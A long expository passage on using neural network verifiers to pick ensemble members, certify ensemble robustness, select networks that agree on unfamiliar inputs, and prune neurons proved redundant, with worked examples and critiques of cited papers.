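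The best choice also depends on ε. N9 was the top replacement for N2 at ε = 0.02 and 0.03, but N10 ranked above it from 0.04 upwards and had the higher average over all six values. The procedure has no rule for combining the scores for different values of ε. Someone who expects disturbances of a certain size should probably use the scores for that size.

For the clothing networks, choosing members by their behaviour on coats helped on other images of coats, including images on which the networks did not all agree. But robustness on one type of clothing did not imply robustness on another, so Amir and colleagues conclude that the agreement points should have roughly the same mix of labels as the training data. In slides for a talk on the paper, they add "(usually)" to the claim that the method improves robustness on other inputs.

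### What the pair queries leave out

In the experiments, Q was narrower than the definition of a mutual error. To save time, Amir and colleagues checked only the runner-up label, the one with the second-highest score on the unaltered image. With ten labels, each network has nine wrong ones, so a pair has 81 combinations of wrong labels that could beat the correct one. The shortened query covers one of them, and the full query is possible but slower. A SAT answer still identifies a genuine mutual error, but an UNSAT answer doesn't rule out an altered image on which both networks choose some other wrong label. The true number of mutual errors could therefore be higher than the reported one, and the ranking could change if some networks choose wrong labels other than the runner-up more often than others do.

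An ensemble's errors also don't depend only on whether pairs of its members err together. If two of five members make the same error, the other three may outweigh them. An ensemble that averages scores can also fail when only one member is wrong. Suppose two members give the correct label a score of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, while a third gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The averages are about 0.42 and 0.58, so the ensemble chooses the wrong label although no two members erred together.

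The convergence argument therefore proves only that each swap reduces the number of mutual errors the verifier found at the agreement points. Amir and colleagues write that each swap improves the ensemble's robust accuracy there. It usually did in experiments, but the argument doesn't guarantee it.

### Weighting members by a certified margin

Another way to handle a mixed group of networks is to keep them all and give the better ones more weight. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019) does this with an algorithm called RobBoost, which chooses the weights using a guaranteed bound on the whole ensemble. This avoids the gap between results for pairs of networks and results for their average.

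The bound is on the margin, which is the correct label's score minus a wrong label's score. If the margin stays positive throughout the ε-ball, the network can't choose that wrong label for any input in the ball. A verifier can bound the margin from below by a linear function, c + L·d, where d is the change to the input, c is a constant and L gives the bound's sensitivity to each coordinate. If every coordinate can change by up to ε, the bound's lowest value is c − ε‖L‖₁, where ‖L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sensitivities.

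For an ensemble with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, which add up to one, the bounds combine in the same way:

M = Σ αₜcₜ − ε‖Σ αₜLₜ‖₁

The ensemble's bound adds the members' sensitivities before taking absolute values, so opposite sensitivities cancel. Suppose two networks have two inputs each and ε = 0.3. One has a margin of at least 0.8 + d₁ + 2d₂, and the other has a margin of at least 0.8 + d₁ − 2d₂. Each bound can fall to 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.1, so neither network has a certificate. With equal weights, the d₂ terms cancel and the ensemble's margin is at least 0.8 + d₁, which never falls below 0.5. The ensemble is therefore provably robust although neither member is, because the input changes that lower the members' margins most are different.

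RobBoost looks for weights that make M large on the training images. It first rescales the networks, because multiplying a network's outputs by ten makes its margins ten times larger without making it more robust. It then adds up max(1 − M, 0) over all images and wrong labels, and adjusts one weight at a time to lower the sum. Two or three passes over the weights are enough. Computing the bounds takes about as long as one pass of robust training, and the rest of the procedure takes one or two hours, compared with hours or days to train each network.

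Before fitting the weights, Zhang and colleagues discard images on which every network has a negative bound. They reason that an ensemble can't help on these images, but the two-network example shows that it sometimes can. This step removed 14% of the CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, so the method may be ignoring some cases where combining networks would help most.

They tested RobBoost on 12 MNIST networks and 11 CIFAR-10 networks with various architectures. "Uncertified" in the table is the share of test images for which the bound could not certify the correct label.

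| Dataset and ε | Uncertified, equal weights | Uncertified, RobBoost | Ordinary error, equal weights | Ordinary error, RobBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.56% | 4.47% | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 13.66% | 12.58% | 2.34% | 1.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 38.60% | 36.61% | 11.33% | 9.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 51.68% | 49.51% | 38.28% | 34.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 74.50% | 74.27% | 62.89% | 60.94% |

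The improvements in certification are consistent but small, about two percentage points at most. RobBoost can also select members, because giving a member zero weight removes it from the ensemble. In four of the five cases, its ensemble was at least about 40% smaller than the one with equal weights.

The weights make less difference when the networks are alike. Zhang and colleagues trained five networks with the same architecture, each on a random 80% of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, equal weights and RobBoost both left 53.61% of images uncertified, compared with 54.73% for the best single network. On MNIST, the best single network left 42.98% uncertified, equal weights left 43.94%, and RobBoost left 42.84%, a gain of only 0.14 percentage points over the best network. A developer whose candidates differ only in their seed should probably expect gains of this size rather than those in the table.

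### Certified members can give a false certificate

A cascade skips the calculation for the ensemble and relies on its members' own certificates. It runs the members in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that the verifier certifies at the given input. The cascade then counts as certified at that input too. If the verifier certifies none of the members, the cascade returns the last member's answer.

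Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that this certificate can be false even when every member's certificate is correct. For example, suppose inputs are single numbers and ε = 1. Network A labels positive numbers "red" and the rest "blue". Network B labels everything "blue".

At the input 0.5, network A has no certificate, because its label changes at 0, which is 0.5 away. Network B has one, so the cascade returns "blue" and counts as certified. At 1.2, network A is more than 1 away from its boundary and has a certificate, so the cascade returns "red". The two inputs are only 0.7 apart. Each network gives the same label at both inputs, as the certificates guarantee, but the cascade switches from network B to network A.

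Mangal and colleagues also built an attack that looks for such switches and ran it on published cascades with two to seven members. Some of their results follow.

| Dataset and ε | Correct and "certified", cascade | Correct after the attack, cascade | Correct and certified, best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 (small networks, exact training) | 96.33% | 11.17% | 95.54% |
| MNIST, 0.3 (small networks) | 65.41% | 7.67% | 56.21% |
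| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (large networks) | 64.87% | 58.15% | 52.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (large networks) | 20.83% | 17.15% | 16.04% |

The attack broke 89% of the supposed certificates on the digits in the first row. Anyone who chose the cascade for its slightly higher certified score would have gotten a much worse classifier than its best member.

The damage varies a lot between cascades. In Mangal and colleagues' results, 7 out of 15 cascades have lower accuracy under attack than the certified accuracy of their best member, although they write that this is almost always the case. All 7 are for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, every cascade's accuracy under attack stayed above its best member's certified accuracy. The evidence against the CIFAR-10 cascades is therefore weaker, but a stronger attack could find more failures, and their certificates are invalid either way.

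Voting offers a sound alternative. Each member votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. Only members without a certificate can change their vote inside the ε-ball. In the worst case they all switch to the strongest rival, so the ensemble is certified if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival

With five members, three certified votes for "7" are enough because they outnumber the two uncertified votes, but two certified votes are not enough when the other three are uncertified.

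Under this rule, members can also be too different. Mangal and colleagues imagine three networks, each correct and certified on 50 out of 100 inputs. If each of the first 75 inputs is certified by two of the three networks, the ensemble is certified on all 75. If all three networks cover the same 50 inputs, the ensemble gains nothing. If each network covered a separate third of the inputs, no input would have more than one certified vote, so the ensemble would have no certificates. The members therefore need to fail on different inputs while most of them succeed on each one, which Mangal and colleagues found difficult to achieve on realistic data.

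The voting rule is cautious because it assumes that all the uncertified members could fail on the same altered input. Pair queries could test that assumption. If the queries for all ten pairs in a five-member ensemble return UNSAT on the full version of Q, at most one member is wrong on any input in the ball. A majority vote is then guaranteed to be correct throughout the ball, even if none of the five networks is robust on its own. Averaging the members' outputs has no such guarantee, because one very confident member can cause an error.

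### Ensemble certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has gone back to certifying the ensemble directly. In *Soft voting robustness in neural network ensembles*, Kovács, Gunics and colleagues (2025) ask whether one failed member can change the decision. They use Marabou to encode an ensemble of five networks that classify digits, along with a copy in which a faulty network replaces one member, and search for an input that the two ensembles label differently. The faulty networks were trained without three of the ten digits. On ordinary test images, one faulty member lowered average accuracy by at most 0.16%, although it reduced the winning label's lead over the second-best label by up to about 12%. The formal check is much more demanding, and for the more complex networks it ran into memory limits on machines with 32 GB.

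The tests and proofs also combine the networks' outputs differently. The tested ensembles average probabilities, but the proofs use the sum of the raw scores because Marabou can't handle softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. The two methods can choose different labels. Suppose three networks choose between two labels, and the raw score of label A minus that of label B is 1, 1 and −3. The sum is −1, so summing chooses B. The probabilities of A are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.05, which average just over 0.50, so averaging chooses A. A proof about summed scores therefore applies only to an ensemble that decides by summing scores.

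*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) avoids the size problem with randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise to the input many times and returns the ensemble's most common answer. If that answer comes up often enough, a theorem guarantees that it stays the most common for all inputs within a certain distance. When the noise has standard deviation σ and the top answer has probability at least p, that distance is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is about 0.64.

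This distance measures the overall length of the change (the square root of the sum of squared changes), so it isn't comparable to the ε of an ε-ball. The certificate is also statistical, because p is estimated from a finite sample and has a small, chosen probability of being too high. However, computing time grows only in proportion to the number of members. Processing 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 33 seconds with one 110-layer network and 162 seconds with five. Networks of this size are far too large for the pair queries described above.

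One version of CEAR weights each of its five members in proportion to its certified accuracy on held-out images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, it certified 20% of images at distance 1.0, compared with 16% for an earlier weighted ensemble and 11% for a single network. On MNIST with σ = 0.5, however, it certified 87% of images at distance 0.5, compared with 92% for a single network. Sadig and colleagues recommend the weighted version for large disturbances. For small ones, they found that combining the outputs by geometric median worked better. This method limits the influence of a single outlying member and does not use certified accuracy to weight the members.

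Other work applies the idea beyond altered images. In *Post-Robustifying Deep Anomaly Detection Ensembles by Model Selection*, Böing, Klüttermann and Müller make trained ensembles that detect unusual data more robust by selecting their members. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) computes the most damage attackers could do to an ensemble by changing labels in its training data.

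## Keeping the networks that agree on unfamiliar inputs

Counting mutual errors requires labeled inputs. Developers often have none for the conditions that matter most, such as an internet link far more congested than any in the training data. Comparing the networks with one another requires no labels, and a verifier can do it for every input in a region.

In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) propose keeping the networks whose outputs stay close together throughout the unfamiliar region. They argue that correct decision rules resemble one another while wrong ones differ, and call this the "Karenina hypothesis" after the opening of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, which says the same of happy and unhappy families. So if several independently trained networks respond alike to an unfamiliar input, their response is probably good. Amir and colleagues extended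 the study in 2024 with a fourth set of experiments and a list of limitations.

### Finding the largest gap between two networks

The method needs an input region Ψ and a distance function d, which measures how far apart two outputs are. For networks with a single output, d can be the absolute difference. The pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT) of two networks is the smallest number α such that their outputs are never more than α apart in the region:

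PDT(N₁, N₂) = min { α : d(N₁(x), N₂(x)) ≤ α for every x in Ψ }

The toy network from the first section computes −|x₁ + x₂|. Suppose a second network computes −(x₁ + x₂). The two networks give the same output whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 2, so their threshold on that square is 0. If the inputs can range from −2 to 2, the networks differ most at (−2, −2), where the first outputs −4 and the second outputs 4, so their threshold is 8.

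A verifier finds the threshold by binary search, as it did for the robot policies' bravery, up to a limit M that the user supplies. Each query tests a value α and gives both networks the same input, as in the queries for mutual errors. P confines the input to the region, and Q requires the outputs to be at least α apart. SAT means the threshold is at least α, and UNSAT means it is lower. For the two toy networks on the large square, with M = 10, the search goes as follows.

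| Can the outputs differ by at least… | Answer | The threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | SAT | 5 and 10 |
| 7.5 | SAT | 7.5 and 10 |
| 8.75 | UNSAT | 7.5 and 8.75 |
| 8.125 | UNSAT | 7.5 and 8.125 |

The search stops once the range is narrow enough. Amir and colleagues used precisions from 0.5 to 20, depending on the size of the outputs.

The threshold measures the largest gap anywhere in the region, so one odd input can determine it. The region is usually a box with a separate range for each input, so it can include combinations of values that never occur in practice. Two controllers that behave alike in every real situation could therefore still have a large threshold.

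### Removing the networks that disagree most

The disagreement score of a network in a pool of k is its average threshold with the others:

DS(Nᵢ) = (sum of PDT(Nᵢ, Nⱼ) over the other networks) / (k − 1)

The selection procedure then works like this:

1. Train the networks with different seeds and keep those that do well under the training conditions.
2. Find the threshold of every pair in the new region.
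3. Compute each remaining network's disagreement score.
4. Remove the 25% of networks with the highest scores and return to step 3. Stop when the scores are nearly equal or after a set number of rounds.

Suppose the pool has three networks, with thresholds of 0.2 for A and B, 1.0 for A and C, and 1.2 for B and C. Their scores are:

- A: (0.2 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.6
- B: (0.2 + 1.2) / 2 = 0.7
- C: (1.0 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.1

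A quarter of three networks is less than one, so in this example the loop removes just one network, C. A and B then both score 0.2, and the loop stops. Most of their earlier scores came from their distance to C, which is why the procedure recomputes the scores after each removal. Recomputing them requires no new queries, because the thresholds of the remaining pairs stay the same.

Nearly equal scores don't guarantee that the remaining networks agree. Three networks that each differ from the other two by 5 have equal scores, and so do any two networks, however much they differ. A user should therefore also check how large the final scores are.

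Amir and colleagues also tried a rule that sorts the scores, finds the largest jump between neighbouring ones and removes every network above it. In the example, the largest jump is from 0.7 to 1.1, so this rule removes C too. A third rule applies whichever of the other two removes more networks in that round.

### Three controllers and an adding machine

For each of four tasks, Amir and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seed and discarded any that did poorly under the training conditions. They then ran the remaining networks under new conditions to learn which were good. The selection procedure did not use these results.

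In Cartpole, a controller pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole balanced on top. The networks trained on a platform from −2.4 to 2.4, with the cart starting near the middle. The new region covered positions from 2.4 to 10 on either side. In 20,000 trials with the cart in the middle of a longer, shifted platform, 5 of the 16 networks earned an average reward above 250, while most of the others earned less than 100.

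In Mountain Car, a car has to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley and reach a flag. In the new conditions, the flag was further up the hill and the car started in a different place, already rolling away from the flag. Twelve of the 16 networks still reached the flag.

Aurora is a controller that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. It reads three statistics about the connection from each of the last ten time steps, which gives it 30 inputs, and outputs a change in the sending rate. In training, the sending rate started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity. In the new conditions, it started at 2 to 8 times the capacity, on a link that could store few waiting packets and discarded most of the excess. Amir and colleagues picked 16 successful networks from more than 100, and 7 of them coped with the new conditions. Rewards in training poorly predicted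 which networks would cope. For example, network 16 had a lower reward than network 15 in training but a higher one in the new conditions.

In the fourth task, each network received ten numbers and had to output the sum of the first two. The training numbers lay between −10 and 10, and the new region ran from −1,000 to 1,000.

| Task | Networks in the pool | New region | Good there | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
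| Cartpole | 16 | Positions up to 10 from the centre, instead of 2.4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mountain Car | 16 | Wider valley, higher flag, car rolling backwards | 12 | 5 |
| Aurora | 16 | Starting rate of 2–8 times capacity, instead of 0.3–1.5 | 7 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 10 | Inputs up to ±1,000, instead of ±10 | 5 | 3 |

Across the four pools, the procedure removed all 29 poor networks and 15 of the 29 good ones, so every network it kept was good. Losing good networks matters little to someone who needs only one. The result is unlikely to be luck, since three networks drawn at random would all be good only 1.8% of the time in Cartpole, 6.3% in Aurora and 8.3% in arithmetic.

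The arithmetic pool made selection easier, however. Amir and colleagues trained 50 networks, measured their errors in the new region, and kept only the five best and the five worst. A developer without labels for that region couldn't narrow the pool this way and would have to choose from all 50. The experiment shows that the scores can separate very good networks from very bad ones, but it doesn't test whether they can rank the 40 in between.

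The 25% rule left exactly three networks every time, so the number kept is a poor measure of how many good ones a pool contained. If the algorithm rounds down the number of networks to remove, a pool of 16 shrinks to 12, 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and then 3. That takes seven rounds, as Amir and colleagues report for Cartpole. The loop then has to stop because a quarter of three rounds down to zero. The five Mountain Car networks seem to combine the results of different rules, since the 25% rule kept networks 8, 10 and 15, while the largest-jump rule kept 2, 4 and 15.

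Cartpole and Mountain Car also used an unusual distance function. In both tasks, the sign of the output gives the direction of the push. The verifier finds the largest gap between two networks' outputs over inputs at which neither pushes left, then the largest gap over inputs at which neither pushes right. The distance is the smaller of the two. This definition ignores every input at which one network pushes left and the other right, even though Amir and colleagues explain it by saying that good and poor controllers may differ in direction as well as strength. At the edge of a platform, the direction of the push determines whether the cart stays on or falls off. The method worked anyway, so the poor networks must also have differed in how hard they pushed when the directions matched.

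For Aurora, Amir and colleagues repeated the test with a second batch of 16 networks trained on longer episodes. Eleven were good in the new region, and all three removal rules kept only good ones. The researchers also changed how often different conditions within the region came up in the simulations, and the procedure still removed all the poor networks. The main advantage of comparing networks over a whole region is that a developer doesn't have to guess how often each condition will occur, as they would if they chose the network that did best in simulations of the new conditions.

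### Pools with few good networks

Three-quarters of the Mountain Car networks were good, so even a weak method might have looked successful. To test for this, Amir and colleagues reran the procedure on smaller pools, each containing the same four poor networks and some of the twelve good ones. They tried every possible combination of good networks for each pool size. The table gives the chance of picking a good network at random before and after the procedure.

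| Good and poor networks | Before | After, 25% rule | After, largest-jump rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 4 | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 and 4 | 66.7% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| 6 and 4 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 96.3% |
| 4 and 4 | 50.0% | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| 2 and 4 | 33.3% | 54.0% | 63.0% |

The procedure helped at every size, but it no longer removed all the poor networks. With four of each kind, the 25% rule kept at least one poor network in 372 of 495 pools. With only two good networks, a rule that keeps three must keep a poor one. (The paper's own table counts all 66 of these pools as having only good survivors, which is impossible.)

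A simplified pool helps to explain when the method fails. Suppose there are g good networks, which agree perfectly, and b poor ones. Every good network is a distance L from every poor one, and any two poor networks are a distance B apart. A good network's thresholds add up to bL, and a poor network's add up to gL + (b − 1)B. The poor networks score worse, as they should, when

gL + (b − 1)B > bL

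If the poor networks differ from each other as much as they differ from the good ones, B = L, and two good networks are enough, however many poor ones there are. If the poor networks all make the same mistake, B = 0, and the method amounts to a majority vote, so the good networks must outnumber the poor ones. In a pool like Cartpole's, with 5 good networks and 11 poor ones, B must be more than 60% of L for the method to work.

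### When wrong networks agree

The method therefore depends on how much wrong networks differ from one another. Amir and colleagues checked this among the networks the procedure removed. Pairs of good networks had a lower average threshold than pairs of poor ones in all five batches, by 21% to 63%. In Cartpole the averages were 4 for good pairs and 8.44 for poor ones, and in the first Aurora batch they were 20.67 and 26.22.

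These results support the hypothesis only weakly. In Cartpole and arithmetic, the procedure removed only two good networks in each, so each average for good networks rests on a single pair. Good networks also didn't always agree. The outputs of the two removed in arithmetic differed by about 180 on some input in the region.

Other research suggests that networks may share mistakes. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) describes a "simplicity bias" in ordinary training, which tends to find the simplest feature that fits the training data. If most training photographs of birds show blue sky, a network may learn to recognise the sky. Changing the random seed doesn't change the photographs, so ten networks could all learn the same shortcut and label an aeroplane in a blue sky "bird". They would agree almost perfectly, so the selection procedure would keep them all. *Evading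 the Simplicity Bias* (2021) reports that ordinary ensembles do not remove this bias.

Pagliardini and colleagues therefore recommend nearly the opposite of selecting for agreement. Their training method, D-BAT, trains a second network to fit the same training data while disagreeing with the first on unfamiliar inputs. With two labels, if the networks give the first label probabilities p and q, the penalty on each unfamiliar input is

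−ln( p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) )

The penalty is 1.71 if both networks give the label a probability of 0.9, but only 0.20 if one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. This pushes the second network to find some other feature, such as the shape of the beak. Afterwards, the developer can average the networks or use a few labelled examples from the new conditions to choose between them.

The better approach depends on what ordinary training produces. If some seeds lead to the right rule and the rest go wrong in different ways, as seems to have happened in Cartpole, the developer can use agreement to pick out the good networks. If every seed leads to the same shortcut, there is no good network to find, and the developer needs different training and some labels.

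The shape of ReLU networks can also cause shared errors. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that the output of such a network approaches a straight line as you move far from its training data in any direction. Suppose several networks learn y = x² from examples between 0 and 1. Beyond 1, each will probably continue with a slope near 2, so at x = 10 they will all predict about 19 when the right answer is 100. In the paper's own experiment with a wave-like function, ensembles were confidently wrong far from the data.

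The same proofs show that ReLU networks can learn to extrapolate a linear function if the training data is varied enough. Adding two numbers is linear, so the arithmetic task was an easier test of the hypothesis than a curved function would have been.

### Evidence from ordinary test data

Researchers have also studied agreement without a verifier, by comparing networks on samples of inputs. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) examines a pattern in which two separately trained networks disagree on about the same share of new inputs as each gets wrong. Someone without labels for those inputs could therefore estimate a network's error rate by training a second network and counting how often the two disagree.

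This supports the idea that agreement is informative, but it also implies that the networks share many errors. Suppose each network is wrong on 10% of inputs, and they disagree on 10%. They must disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of inputs and exactly one would be wrong on 18%, which is more than the total disagreement. For them to disagree on only 10%, both must be wrong on at least 5%, so at least half of each network's errors are on inputs the other also gets wrong.

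The pattern held for many kinds of unfamiliar images in that study, but not all. The theory behind it requires a well-calibrated ensemble, meaning that labels predicted with 70% probability, for example, are right 70% of the time. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration gets worse as the ensemble's members disagree more, so the pattern may fail when people most need it. Checking calibration on new data also requires the correct labels for that data.

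*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found a related pattern across a wide range of networks and datasets that lets researchers predict accuracy on unfamiliar data from agreement alone, but it does not claim that the pattern is universal. In the broadest comparison so far, *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten ways of predicting performance without labels, including agreement, on 1,444 trained networks and 29 datasets. Most worked well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural changes, such as a new camera location or a different population. The four tasks above mostly stretched known quantities beyond their usual range, so it is unclear how well selecting for agreement would work under natural changes.

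Shared errors also occur in much larger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In data on 349 models, every pair matched more often than the 12.7% expected by chance, and pairs of more accurate models matched more often still. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that language models judging other models' answers shared errors about as much when they came from different providers as when they came from the same one. If even changing the provider doesn't make errors independent, changing the seed probably won't either.

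This doesn't rule out the method, because wrong networks only need to differ from each other more than right ones do, and they can do that without being fully independent. But close agreement among ten networks is much weaker evidence than ten independent confirmations would be.

### More than one good answer

Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a problem has a single solution. Many control problems have several. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a network that always goes left and one that always goes right may both be excellent, but they will disagree strongly. In a pool of twelve networks that go left and four that go right, the procedure would probably remove the four first, even if they performed better. This may be one reason it removed so many good networks in Mountain Car, where the car can reach the flag through different patterns of pushing.

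The method has other limitations too. The user must know the range of each input in advance, and setting those ranges can take expertise. For Aurora, somebody had to translate "severe congestion" into numerical limits on 30 inputs. When one network's inputs come from another network, sensible limits may be very hard to find. The verifier also handles only certain kinds of network, and each query can be slow.

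The method also doesn't guarantee that the selected networks are correct. Each UNSAT answer proves that two networks' outputs stay within a certain distance of each other, but not that either is close to the right answer. Amir and colleagues reran Mountain Car to address the concern about pools with few good networks, but they report no similar experiment for networks that share an error. One could train a pool on data with a known shortcut, such as the blue sky, and see which networks the method keeps.

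### Choosing for agreement or for different errors

Ensemble selection, which some of the same researchers developed, seems to do the reverse, because it removes networks that often make mistakes on the same inputs as others. In that study, Amir and colleagues warn about ten networks that behave identically in some region and so make the same mistakes. Selecting for agreement would give all ten a perfect score there.

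Selecting for agreement compares networks' outputs over a whole region without checking which output is right. Ensemble selection counts the cases in which two networks are both wrong, using only small neighbourhoods of points with known labels. The table shows how each method treats two classifiers on a single input.

| The two classifiers | Selecting for agreement | Ensemble selection |
|---|---|---|
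| Both right | Favours the pair | No shared error |
| One right, one wrong | Counts against the pair | No shared error |
| Both wrong, same label | Favours the pair | Shared error |
| Both wrong, different labels | Counts against the pair | Shared error |

Two networks that are right everywhere do well under both methods. The methods conflict when only one network is wrong or when both make the same mistake.

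The toy classifiers from the previous section show how selecting for agreement differs from ensemble selection. Around the point (0.5, 0.5), where the correct label is "near", the first classifier was wrong only when x₁ + x₂ was at least 1.5, and the second only when it was at most 0.5. If a third classifier were an exact copy of the first, selecting for agreement would remove the second, because it is the only one that differs from the others. Ensemble selection would keep the second and replace one of the two copies, because they make the same errors.

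Both choices can be sensible. When a single network is deployed, nothing corrects its mistakes, so a developer wants the one most likely to be right. An ensemble can outvote one member's mistake if the others don't share it. The disagreement scores could serve both purposes, since Amir and colleagues also suggest using them to find networks that differ a lot and combine those into an ensemble.

A developer can also select networks that agree and then average their outputs. Amir and colleagues did this with three arithmetic networks. On 5,000 inputs from the new region, the networks' largest errors were 69.7, 56.9 and 84.8, while the largest error of their average was 35.6. The selected networks' errors therefore still differed enough for averaging to help. However, the paper identifies the third network as number 10 in one place and number 9, one of the five poor networks, in another.

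Labels are most useful when a pool splits into two groups of networks that agree among themselves but not with the other group. The disagreement scores will tend to favour the larger group, whether or not it is right. The verifier's SAT answers already include inputs on which the groups differ. A developer could have an expert label a few of those inputs, or simulate what happens next, before deciding which group to keep.

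## Removing only neurons proved redundant

A verifier that compares two networks over a whole region can also help shrink a single network. If it proves that a smaller version gives the same output as the original for every input in the region, a developer can deploy the smaller version instead.

Ordinary pruning does not prove that the parts it removes are redundant. The usual method deletes the connections with the smallest weights, retrains the rest and checks the accuracy on test data. But the size of a weight is only a rough guide to whether a network needs it. *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Gokulanathan, Feldsher et al., 2019) gives a small example in which all the weights have the same size. Two neurons, v₂ and v₃, always have equal values, and a third computes v₄ = v₂ − v₃. The third neuron is therefore always zero and does nothing, but the size of its weights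 does not distinguish it from the others.

Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, checked how often pruning by size misses connections like these. They listed the connections they could delete without changing the output, then ranked all the network's connections by size. Some of the harmless ones were so large that pruning by size would reach them only after deleting about 99% of the network. When both methods deleted the same number of connections, pruning by size left 18% of the harmless ones in place. The paper also cites evidence that ordinary pruning reduces accuracy much more for some classes than for others, which an overall accuracy figure can hide.

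A smaller network proved equivalent to the original needs no retraining, and anything already proved about the original's outputs in that region is also true of the smaller network. The drawbacks are the computing time and, in most experiments so far, a much smaller reduction in size.

### Dead neurons in the collision-avoidance networks

The main test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for unmanned aircraft. A prototype consists of 45 neural networks. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, or 300 hidden neurons in total. The networks have to fit into a drone's limited memory, so even a modest reduction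 in size is useful.

Gokulanathan and colleagues built a tool called NNSimplify that looks for dead neurons, which are ReLUs that output zero for every possible input. Deleting a dead neuron and its connections changes nothing. The tool works in three steps:

1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and cross off every neuron that outputs something other than zero at least once.
2. For each neuron still on the list, ask the verifier whether any input can make its output non-zero.
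3. Delete the neurons for which the answer is UNSAT, along with any others that no longer feed into anything.

The first step takes little computation and ruled out about 92% of the neurons. The second takes a lot of computation, but each query needs only the layers before the neuron being checked, because later layers can't affect it. A query about a second-layer neuron, for example, involves only that neuron and the 50 ReLUs of the first layer.

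The 45 networks have 13,500 hidden neurons in total, and 1,069 remained candidates for removal after random inputs ruled out the rest. With a limit of four hours per query, 535 queries returned UNSAT, 15 returned SAT, and 519 timed out. The tool deletes a neuron only if an UNSAT answer proves it redundant, so it removed 535 neurons, or 4% of the total. Most networks lost between 11 and 15 neurons, and one lost 29.

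The timeouts alone took about 86 days of machine time. Many of the 519 neurons whose queries timed out may well be dead, since 97% of the queries that finished were UNSAT. But even if all 519 are dead, the total would rise only to 7.8%, so a better verifier could at most double the reduction.

The proofs also don't quite prove that the deleted neurons always output zero. The Marabou verifier cannot express "not equal to zero", so each query checked whether a neuron's output could reach 0.01. An UNSAT answer therefore shows only that the output stays below 0.01. Gokulanathan and colleagues tried other thresholds and removed almost the same neurons each time, which suggests that these neurons really are dead.

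### Folding a neuron into the next layer

A ReLU that is always on is redundant too, because it passes its input through unchanged. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, remove such neurons by folding them into the next layer.

Suppose a neuron computes v = 1 + 2x₁ − x₂ and this sum is never negative. A neuron in the next layer computes the sum u = 3 + 4v, plus some terms from other neurons. Substituting the first formula into the second gives u = 7 + 8x₁ − 4x₂, plus the same other terms. Once every neuron that used v has a new formula of this kind, nothing needs v any more. In general, if v = b + Σcᵢxᵢ and u = b′ + c·v + (other terms), the new formula is

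u = (b′ + c·b) + Σ c·cᵢ·xᵢ + (other terms)

The toy network from the first section computes y = −a − b, where a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0). If both inputs lie between 0 and 2, a is always on and b is always off. Both neurons can then be removed, which leaves y = −x₁ − x₂. If the inputs can range from −2 to 2, each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, so neither is redundant in this way.

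Folding a neuron can make a network larger, because it connects the layer before the deleted neuron directly to the layer after it. Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, calculate when folding makes a network smaller. If each layer has 50 neurons, deleting one removes 101 numbers (50 incoming weights, 50 outgoing weights and a constant), but the direct connections add 2,500 weights. Other neurons folded from the same layer can share those connections, so the network shrinks only if a developer folds at least 25 of the 50. The share of neurons removed can therefore overstate how much memory a developer saves. Removing dead neurons adds no connections.

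### Four kinds of redundancy

Lahav and Katz call a neuron phase-redundant if it is always on or always off. The verifier checks whether each candidate neuron's input can ever be positive, or ever negative. Removing a phase-redundant neuron leaves every output unchanged, so a developer can remove any number of them together.

A neuron can also switch on and off without affecting the output, because later layers cancel it out. This is called forward redundancy. Suppose a ReLU's output r feeds two neurons, p = max(r + 1, 0) and q = max(r, 0), and the network outputs p − q. Since r is never negative, the output is always 1. Replacing r with zero can change p and q, but their difference stays 1. To find such neurons, the verifier compares the original network with a copy in which a linear function, such as zero, replaces the neuron. It checks whether the two can ever give different outputs for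 the same input.

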